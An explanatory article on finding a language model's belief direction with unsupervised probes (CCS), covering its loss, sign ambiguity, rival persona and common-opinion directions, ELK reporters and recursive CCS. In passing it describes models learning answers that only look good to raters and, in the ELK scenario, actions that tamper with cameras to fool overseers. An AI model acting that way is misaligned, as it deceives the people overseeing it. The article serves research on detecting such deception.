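# Choosing among several consistent belief directions in a language model

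## What is a belief direction, and why can a search find several?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Its output is an unreliable guide to what it has learned about the world. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave two reasons. A model that imitates human writing will repeat human misconceptions, and a model that people reward for good answers may learn to produce answers that only look good to them. They proposed searching inside the model, instead of relying on its output, for something that behaves as a belief should. The search is for a *belief direction*, which is a line through the space of the model's internal states, with statements the model treats as true towards one end and those it treats as false towards the other.

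Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that representing the beliefs associated with different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. Any of these views can be as coherent as the model's own, so a search that looks only for coherence may return any of them.

### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

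A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) informally describes the activation as a summary of the text so far. In the open model Llama-2-7b, the list has 4,096 entries, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A *direction* is a fixed list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how far the point lies along the direction.

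A linear *probe* is a small classifier that turns this score into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is the activation, θ is the direction, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes θ and b but not the language model. The usual way to train a probe is to fit θ and b to statements that people have labeled true or false. This works for facts people know, but the probe also learns the labelers' mistakes, and there are no labels for questions that no human can answer.

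*Contrast pairs* remove the need for labels. The experimenter writes out a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One text is true and the other false, but the experimenter doesn't need to know which. The experimenter then runs both texts through the model and records the activation at the last token of each.

Those two activations differ because one text is true and the other false, and also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the second difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The remaining difference within each pair should then mostly concern truth.

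Small choices of wording can spoil this. Vicidomini uses a different kind of pair ("The Sun is a star", "The Sun is a planet") and ends each sentence with a full stop, so that both activations come from the same token. Without the full stop, a direction fitted at the model's input, before any layer had run, separated true from false slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.534 over six models. (AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.) The model had not yet judged anything at that stage, so the signal came from the differing words themselves.

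### The CCS loss

The method of Burns and colleagues, *contrast-consistent search* or CCS, trains a probe on unlabelled pairs by penalising incoherence. Let p⁺ be the probability that the probe assigns to the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability it assigns to the "No" text. The penalty, or loss, for the pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The right-hand term measures confidence and is zero when at least one probability is zero.

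If the probe gives the pair (1, 0), the loss is (1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0. This is the lowest possible loss, since squares are never negative. If the probe gives (0.5, 0.5), which favors neither answer, the loss is (0.5 − (1 − 0.5))² + min(0.5, 0.5)² = 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. This pair is perfectly consistent, so without the confidence term a probe could reach a loss of zero by giving 0.5 to both answers on every question. The consistency term is also needed, because a probe that gives (0, 0), marking both answers as false, has a confidence term of zero but a consistency term of 1.

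Training adjusts θ and b to minimize the average loss over all the pairs. To answer a question, one averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which estimate the same probability, and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5.

The success of CCS was a new finding in 2022. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues attributed this to the special structure of truth, which they thought few other features of a model would share.

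In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one term of the loss removed. On statements about which country a city lies in, the full loss gave 99% accuracy and the confidence term alone gave 98%. The consistency term alone, supposedly central to the method, gave only 70%. They explain that the consistency term is easy to satisfy. Along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every text gets a probability near 0.5, so every pair adds up to about 1. The confidence term favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, and these correspond to prominent features. The search therefore selects largely for prominence, and the most prominent feature is not guaranteed to be a belief.

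### Why one bit must come from outside

Reversing the signs of θ and b in any trained probe changes each output p to 1 − p, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The pair (1, 0), for example, becomes (0, 1). The consistency term stays the same, since (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)². The confidence term also stays the same if the pair is consistent, because then 1 − p⁺ = p⁻. A probe that labels every true statement as true therefore has the same loss as its reversed version, which labels every true statement as false.

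When a probe's outputs for a pair are not quite consistent, its loss can differ slightly from that of its mirror image, because the original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. For example, a probe forced to give the same answer k to everything has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4 rather than the expected 0.5. This asymmetry favours low outputs whichever side of the pair is true. Farquhar and colleagues remove it by including 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the minimum, which gives mirror images exactly the same loss.

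Something other than the loss must therefore determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored their predictions with each end treated as "true" and kept the higher accuracy. This takes only one bit of information from the labels for a whole test set, but it also means that no reported accuracy can fall below 50%. Practice has changed little since. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) keeps whichever sign gives the higher AUROC, and the research group EleutherAI used labelled examples in the same way for its successor to CCS.

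Vicidomini's method has the same ambiguity as the CCS loss. It finds a truth axis by taking the difference between the two activations in each pair and computing the direction along which these differences are largest overall. Changing which member of a pair counts as true multiplies that pair's difference by −1, but the computation uses only the product of each difference with itself, so the minus signs cancel. Scrambling every label in the dataset would therefore not change the axis, and the method still needs one bit of supervision to determine which end of the axis represents truth.

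Logic could in principle show which class is "true" and which is "false". If a probe puts two statements in opposite classes, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The class the probe assigns to that compound is therefore the "false" class. Burns and colleagues describe this idea in an appendix, assuming the model can handle such compounds, but they did not use it in their evaluations.

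### Three candidates and four questions

Orienting a direction is a much smaller problem than picking the right one. Suppose a model's activations carry three separate sets of verdicts. The first is the model's own belief, which for now means what the model itself takes to be true. The second is common human opinion. The third belongs to a *persona*, a speaker whose views the model reproduces in a given context. Here the persona is a Ptolemaic astronomer, who places a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. Each set corresponds to a *candidate direction*, one that passes the consistency test and so might be the model's belief.

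The verdicts below are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the pair (p⁺, p⁻), so (1, 0) means a confident "Yes" and (0, 1) means a confident "No".

| Question | Model's own belief | Common human opinion | Ptolemaic astronomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is ice frozen water? (ordinary fact) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Are the Earth and Sun closest in the northern summer? (popular misconception) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
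| Does the Earth orbit the Sun? (the persona denies it) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Is there life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa? (nobody has checked) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| **Average CCS loss** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The astronomer answers the question about summer correctly because Ptolemy's Sun moves on a circle that is not centred on Earth, and it is closest to Earth in late autumn. The astronomer answers no to the question about Europa because Jupiter has no moons in Ptolemy's system.

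Every cell is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The loss of (1, 0) is zero, as worked out above, and the loss of (0, 1) is (0 − (1 − 1))² + min(0, 1)² = 0. All three columns therefore have zero loss, although any two of them disagree on two of the four questions. This is possible because the loss is calculated only from the values assigned to "Yes" and "No", without using the correct answers.

Giving the search the missing bit, by telling it that ice is frozen water, does not help here. Every column already agrees with that statement, so each keeps its orientation and none drops out. The trick with "and" does not help either, because an astronomer who rejects "the Earth orbits the Sun" and reasons properly will also reject "ice is frozen water and the Earth orbits the Sun".

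### Theorem 1: any labelling has a perfect probe

Farquhar and colleagues proved (Theorem 1) that for every function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, there is a probe that has the lowest possible CCS loss and whose answers are exactly h. The function might record the right answers, an astronomer's answers, or the result of a coin toss for each question, so the result is not limited to the three columns.

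The proof consists of writing the probe down. For each question q, let p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). Then:

- The consistency term is (h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q))))² = (h(q) − h(q))² = 0.
- The confidence term is min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0, because h(q) is either 0 or 1 and so one of the two quantities is 0.
- The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is ½(h(q) + h(q)) = h(q).

The loss is zero on every pair and cannot be lower. ∎

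The four questions in the table have 2⁴ = 16 such labellings, all with zero loss. These form eight mirror-image pairs, so the bit that fixes the sign leaves eight possibilities. A hundred questions have 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, and fixing the sign still removes only half of them.

A companion theorem covers probes that output probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. With the corrected confidence term, replacing p by 1 − p on any chosen set of questions does not change the loss. For example, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both give a loss of 0.04. This applies the mirror-image argument to individual questions instead of all of them together, so any probe can be turned into any classifier without changing the loss.

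The theorem shows that a suitable probe exists as a mathematical function, but Farquhar and colleagues are explicit that the probe may not be linear and that training may not find it. For example, a linear probe cannot answer "Yes" to every question in the training set. After normalisation, the "Yes" activations average to zero, and so do the "No" activations, so the probe's average score is b for both groups. To answer "Yes" every time, it would need positive scores for one group and negative scores for the other, so b would have to be both positive and negative.

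Restricting the search to linear probes rules out few labellings when there are few questions. Schouten and Bloem note that probing datasets often contain fewer samples than the activations have dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred pairs, a linear probe can usually match any labelling that contains at least one "Yes" and one "No", with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. Testing probes on new questions rules out more labellings, because only a probe that follows something the model computes will generalise to questions outside its training set. This test eliminates most of the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, but those that follow common opinion or a persona's opinion can pass it, because the model may compute these opinions for new questions too.

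### What training finds in practice

The data, the prompt, the model and the random starting point all affect which of the permitted probes a search finds. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, which the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, accuracy at sorting positive from negative reviews fell to chance, and a substantial share of CCS runs sorted the texts by the added word with 100% accuracy. A model further trained to follow instructions was less affected by the added words. In a related experiment, the probes tracked the stated opinion of a character called Alice.

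This can happen without a planted distraction. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on COPA, a dataset in which the model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. CCS averaged 59% over 30 random starts, with a best run of 68%. They then computed a set of directions, ranked by how strongly each separates the members of a pair. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, because the two answers often differed in that respect too. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, so the information was in the model but was less prominent than pleasantness.

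Even directions that do concern truth come in several versions. Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. It reached an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it nearly always scored false negated statements above true ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions also change with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports several accurate truth directions at right angles to one another, some of which work across many subjects and some in only one. A second direction in the same model may therefore represent the same belief in another format rather than a different belief, and the angle between the two directions is not enough to tell which.

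Users should worry most when the rival feature is itself a point of view. Canavan and colleagues used statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and, separately, for political stance, which was unrelated to correctness. They asked Llama 3.1 8B about factual correctness. All but one of the unsupervised methods they tried gave answers closer to the political labels than to the factual ones. The exception was a method that pools many probes. They could see this only because they had both sets of labels, so someone who uses CCS because no labels exist would not notice the problem.

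## What would make one direction the model's own belief?

A direction that tracks political stance is plainly wrong for questions about facts, but specifying the right direction is harder. The literature uses "what the model itself takes to be true" in several senses, which lead to different conclusions on the questions that people get wrong or cannot check, where a probe would be most useful.

### The information behind the predictions

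*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses the model to search for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever happens. To predict the footage, the model may have to represent the tampering, in which case it contains information that the footage doesn't show.

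Suppose engineers add a *reporter*, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. A probe is a very simple reporter. People train the reporter on situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of them. A *direct reporter*, also called a direct translator, turns the model's internal state into an answer. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching footage of the vault would give. The two differ only where the footage would fool a person, and in those cases the people training the reporter can't supply the right label.

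In the invented example with the Ptolemaic astronomer, a direct reporter gives the verdicts in the column for the model's own belief, and a simulator of an average person gives those in the column for common opinion. The two disagree only about the northern summer and life on Europa. An experimenter who knows that the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January can label the summer question "No", which rules out the simulator of an average person. That label doesn't rule out a simulator of the experimenter, and nobody can label the Europa question.

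The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss ways to tell the two reporters apart without such labels. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the model's internal state changes. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks one of the possible worlds that fit what the person sees and answers as if that world were real. Its answers then vary with the internal state, even though it hasn't translated any of that state.

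An advantage of this definition of the target is that nobody has to decide whether a model has a mind. However, it assumes that the model's internal state holds an answer that human concepts can express. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If a model stores only scattered statistics about icy moons, there may be no answer about Europa to translate into human terms.

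### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start from the job that beliefs do. They count a representation as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards:

- *Accuracy*: its verdicts are mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to be right.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts obey logic and probability, extend to compounds built with "and" or "not", and survive rephrasing.
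- *Uniformity*: the same decoding rule works across subjects. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation when it determines what to output.

Coherence does not rule out any of the three columns, because all three have zero loss. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that coherence alone is too weak. Uniformity does not help much either, because common opinion covers as many subjects as the truth does.

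Accuracy is a better test, but it only helps exclude the astronomer. Herrmann and Levinstein restrict the test to settled questions that the model should be able to answer, much as someone interpreting an unknown language would start with sentences about whether it is raining. On the questions about ice and the Earth's orbit, the model's own belief and common opinion both score two out of two, while the astronomer scores one. The summer question would distinguish the model's own belief from common opinion, but only if the tester is already confident that the model doesn't share the misconception.

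Even simple confounds can go unnoticed. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that another team had trained for accuracy on statements containing "not". On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Negations are easy to add to a dataset, but separating truth from "true and believed by most Westerners" requires settled truths that most Westerners reject, which are much harder to collect.

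The remaining criterion is whether the model uses the direction as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a person who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief. Real cases are harder to interpret because beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with goals. For example, a liar needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, but acts on them differently.

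Which direction a model uses also depends on context. The model presumably relies on the astronomer's verdicts when it plays the astronomer and on other verdicts when it writes an encyclopedia entry. Both directions could then pass. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation, so their standards do not determine which context should count.

### The default assistant's stance

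One way to specify the context is to name a speaker. A chat model's *default assistant* is the persona it shows when nobody has asked for a different one. A claim is a *default belief* if the default assistant consistently treats it as true when it has no incentive to lie.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, using only the model's outputs. They count a model as believing something if it consistently says so when asked directly, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. A model that flatters users would pass that test, so the definition of default belief needs the condition about incentives. A tester would ask the same question in many wordings, without revealing the user's opinion, assigning the model a role or rewarding a particular answer. The tester would then look for the direction that reproduces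 the model's consistent answers.

Training offers another reason to single out the assistant. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas a false daydream is not. If a model has learned only to predict text, its internal states work as they should whenever they help predict text, even when a falsehood predicts it better. By this argument, none of those states is a belief. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for these states. But human raters reward what they think is true, so the standard could just as well become agreement with the raters, which a human simulator would also meet.

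Default belief would be of little interest if models said one thing and acted on another. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three domains, with 500 cases in each: patients who might need a test for chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with results to predict. For every case they put 16 separate questions to the model. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then fitted a single number z between 0 and 1 to each case, representing the model's degree of belief. Each decision followed the formula

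logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

Here logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)), and each type of decision has its own α and β. Because β is positive, a stronger belief makes the action more likely. If a model had no stable belief about a case, a z inferred from some of its answers would not help predict the others.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, z helped a great deal. Concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, was between 0.8 and 0.95. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

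Some of the decisions were also worded in three equivalent ways. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when 2p − (1 − p) > 0, so when the event's probability p is above 1/3. The model should therefore treat the bet the same as an instruction to act above a probability of 33.3%, or a warning that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was worded as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

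So a capable model's stated beliefs guide its decisions, at least in one-off choices of this kind. This doesn't show that the beliefs are the model's own, since a model that stated common opinion and acted on it would fit the formula equally well. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the decisions carried information about the real outcome beyond what z carried, and in capable models they usually found little. If an unstated, better-informed belief had guided the decisions, they should have found more. This check would not detect a better-informed belief that never affected the decisions.

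They also found that a model's belief depends partly on the conversation. They had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Which passage the model had written accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. So on an uncertain matter like Europa, a default belief may be more like an average over conversations than a fixed answer.

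### If only personas have beliefs

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write mainly about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. They describe such a model as a simulator that plays characters but has no beliefs or goals of its own, and say that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down".

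Shanahan and colleagues use the example of twenty questions. A person asks the model to think of an object and, after some guessing, to reveal it. If the person regenerates the last answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, so it never had one object in mind. They treat factual errors similarly. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. A person who said this would be honestly mistaken, but Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as playing the part of a knowledgeable person in 2018.

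*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this picture to trained assistants. A model first learns to simulate many characters. Later training acts as evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding an answer strengthens the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted that answer and weakens the rest. The result is still a range of possible Assistants, and *The Persona Selection Model* does not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context.

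Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant and risky to attribute them to the underlying model. But one of their examples shows why the underlying model still matters. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character wrong on purpose or may be wrong too. Likewise, if an assistant says that the Earth is closest to the Sun in the northern summer, the model may contain the right answer and be portraying an assistant who gets it wrong, or it may contain no better answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that when assistants miscount the letters in "strawberry", the underlying model probably doesn't know the number either, which treats the model as something that can know or fail to know.

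In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the question of whether models have genuine minds by using the term "quasi-beliefs". He attributes these to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that someone will eventually have to determine whether a quasi-belief is a belief. Researchers can choose among directions without settling that question, because the same evidence would bear on identifying a belief as on identifying a quasi-belief.

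Who holds the belief matters more for that choice. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend three candidates: the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all the conversations in which the same model adopts it. On the third option, default belief belongs to the assistant across conversations. They also distinguish personas, which are stable and recur, from roles, which are shallower. The Ptolemaic astronomer may be only a role that leaves the assistant's beliefs intact. They cite one study in which a truth direction classified statements differently depending on the persona, and another in which ordinary role-play left truth representations largely unchanged.

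### Can any candidate be privileged?

To see where these definitions differ, suppose a chat model bases its predictions on the verdicts in the first column (the model's own belief) of the invented example. Training on human ratings has made its default assistant give the common opinion instead, and users sometimes ask the model to play the astronomer.

| Target | Closest to the Sun in the northern summer? | Life on Europa? |
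|---|---|---|
| Direct reporter | No | Yes |
| Four standards | Accuracy favours "No"; use depends on the task | Accuracy can't be scored; use depends on the task |
| Default belief | Yes | No |
| Beliefs of personas only | Yes for the assistant, no for the astronomer | No for both |

One could argue from the bottom row that no direction should be called the model's own belief. On this view, only personas hold beliefs, and a model can produce countless personas, none of which has a better claim than the others to be the model.

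The last step is the weakest when the model is a trained assistant. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles. The resulting activations differed mainly along a range from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to figures such as ghosts and demons. Beckmann and Butlin add that models leave the assistant's end of this range only under pressure from the conversation. The assistant's preferences can even show up outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a puzzle about dice and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model completed the toss with the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal odds.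 This is evidence about preferences, and beliefs may not spread the same way.

Even a privileged persona can share representations with other personas. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training models on third-person stories about human characters can transfer those characters' traits to the assistant, which suggests that their representations overlap. In a small experiment on one conversation, Beckmann and Butlin found that the activations that distinguish the assistant from other personas seem to describe the user while the model is reading the user's words. If belief works like this, the same direction could represent what the assistant believes at one word and what someone else believes at another.

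Personas are also probably not the only thing that matters. To write a good argument between the astronomer and a modern critic, a model needs the information both that Jupiter has moons and that the astronomer denies it. The model can use the first fact without attributing it to either character, and a direct reporter could read it out even if only characters can be said to have beliefs.

The argument shows that "the model's belief" is incomplete until someone specifies a speaker or a use. One direction could still be privileged in a relative sense, either because it represents the default assistant's stance or because the model relies on it across the widest range of tasks and speakers. Which of these is worth finding depends on the purpose. An auditor trying to catch an assistant in a lie needs the assistant's default belief, even if that belief is a popular error, because an assistant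 that repeats an error it believes is not lying. But someone who wants to learn about Europa would get only the raters' guess from the same direction.

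## Can all the consistent directions be listed?

A complete list of candidates would make it easier to choose a direction, whichever definition of belief one prefers. Collin Burns, first author on the CCS paper, argued in 2022 that this list would be short, since he expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. On most questions, a language model benefits from representing whether an answer is true and whether people would think it true, but it rarely benefits from representing whether a particular celebrity would agree, unless the prompt asks about that celebrity.

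Burns suggested finding the consistent directions one at a time. The experimenter runs CCS, then looks for another feature that has a low loss and is decorrelated from the first, and so on. The experimenter would then use unlabelled tests to pick the model's own belief from the list. Burns imagined this would take one to three bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question, so three bits can pick one candidate out of eight.

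"Decorrelated" could mean that two features give unrelated answers, or that their directions are at right angles. Two directions at right angles can still give the same answer to every question, and most of the later dispute comes from this.

### Recursive CCS

The right-angle version is easier to run. Nora Belrose proposed it, and Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, carried it out under the name recursive CCS:

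1. Train a CCS probe as usual and call its direction θ₁.
2. Train a new CCS probe, allowing only directions at right angles to the first, so that θ₂ · θ₁ = 0.
3. Train a third probe at right angles to both, and continue in the same way. Each new direction must be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

This is the same as removing the component along every earlier direction from the activations before training the next probe, so no probe can reuse an earlier probe's score.

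Roger used UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which had learned only to predict text. For each model, Roger kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. With probes trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, and least on UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

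Some of that accuracy is possible without training. Roger also tested untrained probes with random directions, and they averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Choosing the better sign afterwards helps a little, but a probe with no information would still score close to 50% on a large balanced dataset. So on these datasets, the difference between true and false texts must appear along many directions. Burns pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

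Roger ran CCS ten times from different random starts on single datasets where it worked well, and it found roughly the same direction each time. Restarting CCS is therefore not a substitute for the right-angle constraint.

### Twenty features or one?

Roger concluded that a model has many truth-like features and that it might be hard to tell which one is its belief. Burns replied in the comments that the important number was how many of the 20 probes were functionally different. Two directions are functionally equivalent if they sort statements into true and false the same way, whatever the angle between them. Burns's best guess was that the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, and that many boundaries can separate them in a space with so many dimensions.

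Another reader gave an example of how this could happen. Suppose every entry of the activation is a copy of one variable X with a little noise added, so that entry i is X + εᵢ. If there are three entries, and X is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, a true statement might have the activation (1.02, 0.97, 1.01). A probe that uses any one of the three entries alone sorts the statements correctly. The three probes' directions are at right angles, but they all measure the same variable. With 20 entries, recursive CCS could return 20 accurate probes for that variable.

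Subtracting the average of the three entries, 1.00, from each of them leaves (0.02, −0.03, 0.01), which is only noise. This deletes one well-chosen direction, (1, 1, 1), and removes everything the three probes relied on.

Roger found something similar in real activations, using the difference between the average activations of the true texts and the false texts. Deleting the component along this difference reduced both CCS and probes trained with labels to about 50% accuracy.

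This happens because removing the difference between the averages leaves the true and false texts with the same average activation, so any linear probe gives both groups the same average score. Readers noted that this follows from linear algebra and would happen with many kinds of data. Roger agreed, but added that it can fail when a few extreme points distort the averages.

Burns thought the result suggested that there was functionally only one truth-like feature. However, two features that happened to agree on the test questions would give the same result. Suppose an activation has two entries, T for the model's own belief and O for common opinion, each equal to 1 for "true" and −1 for "false". On ordinary questions both are right, so true statements have the activation (1, 1) and false ones have (−1, −1). The difference between the average true and average false activations lies along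 the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction turns every activation into (0, 0), so both features seem to disappear together.

But the model rejects the statement that the Earth and Sun are closest in the northern summer, which most people accept. The statement's activation is (−1, 1), which has no component along (1, 1), so the deletion leaves it unchanged. An experiment on ordinary questions couldn't have revealed that the two features are different.

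### How many bits does the choice need?

Picking one of 20 directions takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Roger argued that at least 20 bits are needed, because combinations of good directions are often good directions too. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Roger based the claim about combinations on earlier experiments in which combining two of the probes gave low loss and high accuracy after the scale and the constant were adjusted.

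Specifying a direction takes 20 bits, but specifying a belief takes fewer if many of the directions sort the statements the same way. In the example with noisy copies, all 1,048,575 combinations that include at least one direction sort the statements identically, so the only bit needed is the one that fixes the sign. Similarly, the model's own belief, common opinion and the Ptolemaic astronomer's beliefs are three candidates however many directions encode each, and choosing among them takes about 1.6 bits.

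The exact direction still matters to someone who wants to delete or change the model's belief. Burns agreed that ordinary CCS is poorly suited to this. He suggested using the CCS classifications to divide the texts into two groups, then taking the difference between the groups' averages. This would give a direction like Roger's without using the correct answers.

### Counting candidates by their verdicts

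To count beliefs rather than directions, one can run every probe on the same questions and compare the outputs. Two probes with the same accuracy may be wrong on the same questions or on different ones.

Suppose two probes are each right on 91% of yes/no questions and their errors are independent. They are both right on 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.81% of the questions and both wrong on 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81%. Because each question has only two possible answers, the probes also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on about 83.6% of the questions in total.

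More generally, if both are wrong on a share s of the questions, they agree on 0.82 + 2s of them.

| Questions both probes get wrong | Questions they agree on |
|---|---|
| 0% (no errors in common) | 82% |
| 0.8% (independent errors) | 83.6% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 9% (identical errors) | 100% |

Agreement well above 83.6% therefore means the probes share errors, which suggests they read the same feature. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS in this way with a simpler method that, like Vicidomini's, uses only the differences within pairs. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. This is good evidence of a common feature, but mislabelled or ambiguous questions can also make unrelated probes appear to make the same errors. Agreement close to 0% also points to a single feature, because one probe is then nearly the same as the other with its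 answers reversed.

The number of distinct directions counted depends heavily on which questions are in the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 990 are ordinary facts and ten are popular misconceptions that the model doesn't share. A probe that reads the model's own belief perfectly and one that reads common opinion perfectly would agree on 99% of the questions. Merging probes with 99% agreement would leave one candidate, even though the two disagree on all ten misconceptions, which are the only questions where the choice between them matters.

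Requiring high accuracy makes this worse. Two probes that each match the labels on 91% of the questions can't disagree on more than 18%, and at 99% accuracy the limit is 2%. Roger's datasets came from standard language tasks that the models could already solve, so they were poorly suited to separating the model's view from the labelers' view. Even a full comparison of the 20 probes' answers on those datasets would not have answered Burns's question.

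*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines two classifiers f and g as equivalent *relative to a dataset D* if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. Adding questions to D can split one equivalence class into several. But new questions of the same type as the labelled ones will hardly ever do so, because classifiers that are nearly perfect on that type of question must give nearly the same answers to it.

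### Searching for probes that disagree

Lee and colleagues wanted to find classifiers that fit the same labelled data but behave differently elsewhere. In their example, every labelled photograph of a cow has grass in the background and every labelled photograph of a camel has sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background. Both would classify every labelled photograph correctly, but they would give different answers for a photograph of a cow in a desert.

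They train one network with several output heads, each of which is a classifier. All the heads learn to match the labels. They also receive unlabelled photographs with unfamiliar combinations of animal and background, and a penalty when one head's answers there reveal much about another's. The penalty is the *mutual information* between the answers of each pair of heads:

I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

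The sum runs over the four combinations of answers a and b. If "Yes" and "No" are equally common and two heads always agree, then P(Yes, Yes) = P(No, No) = ½, and I = 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. If the heads are independent, every fraction equals 1, so I is zero.

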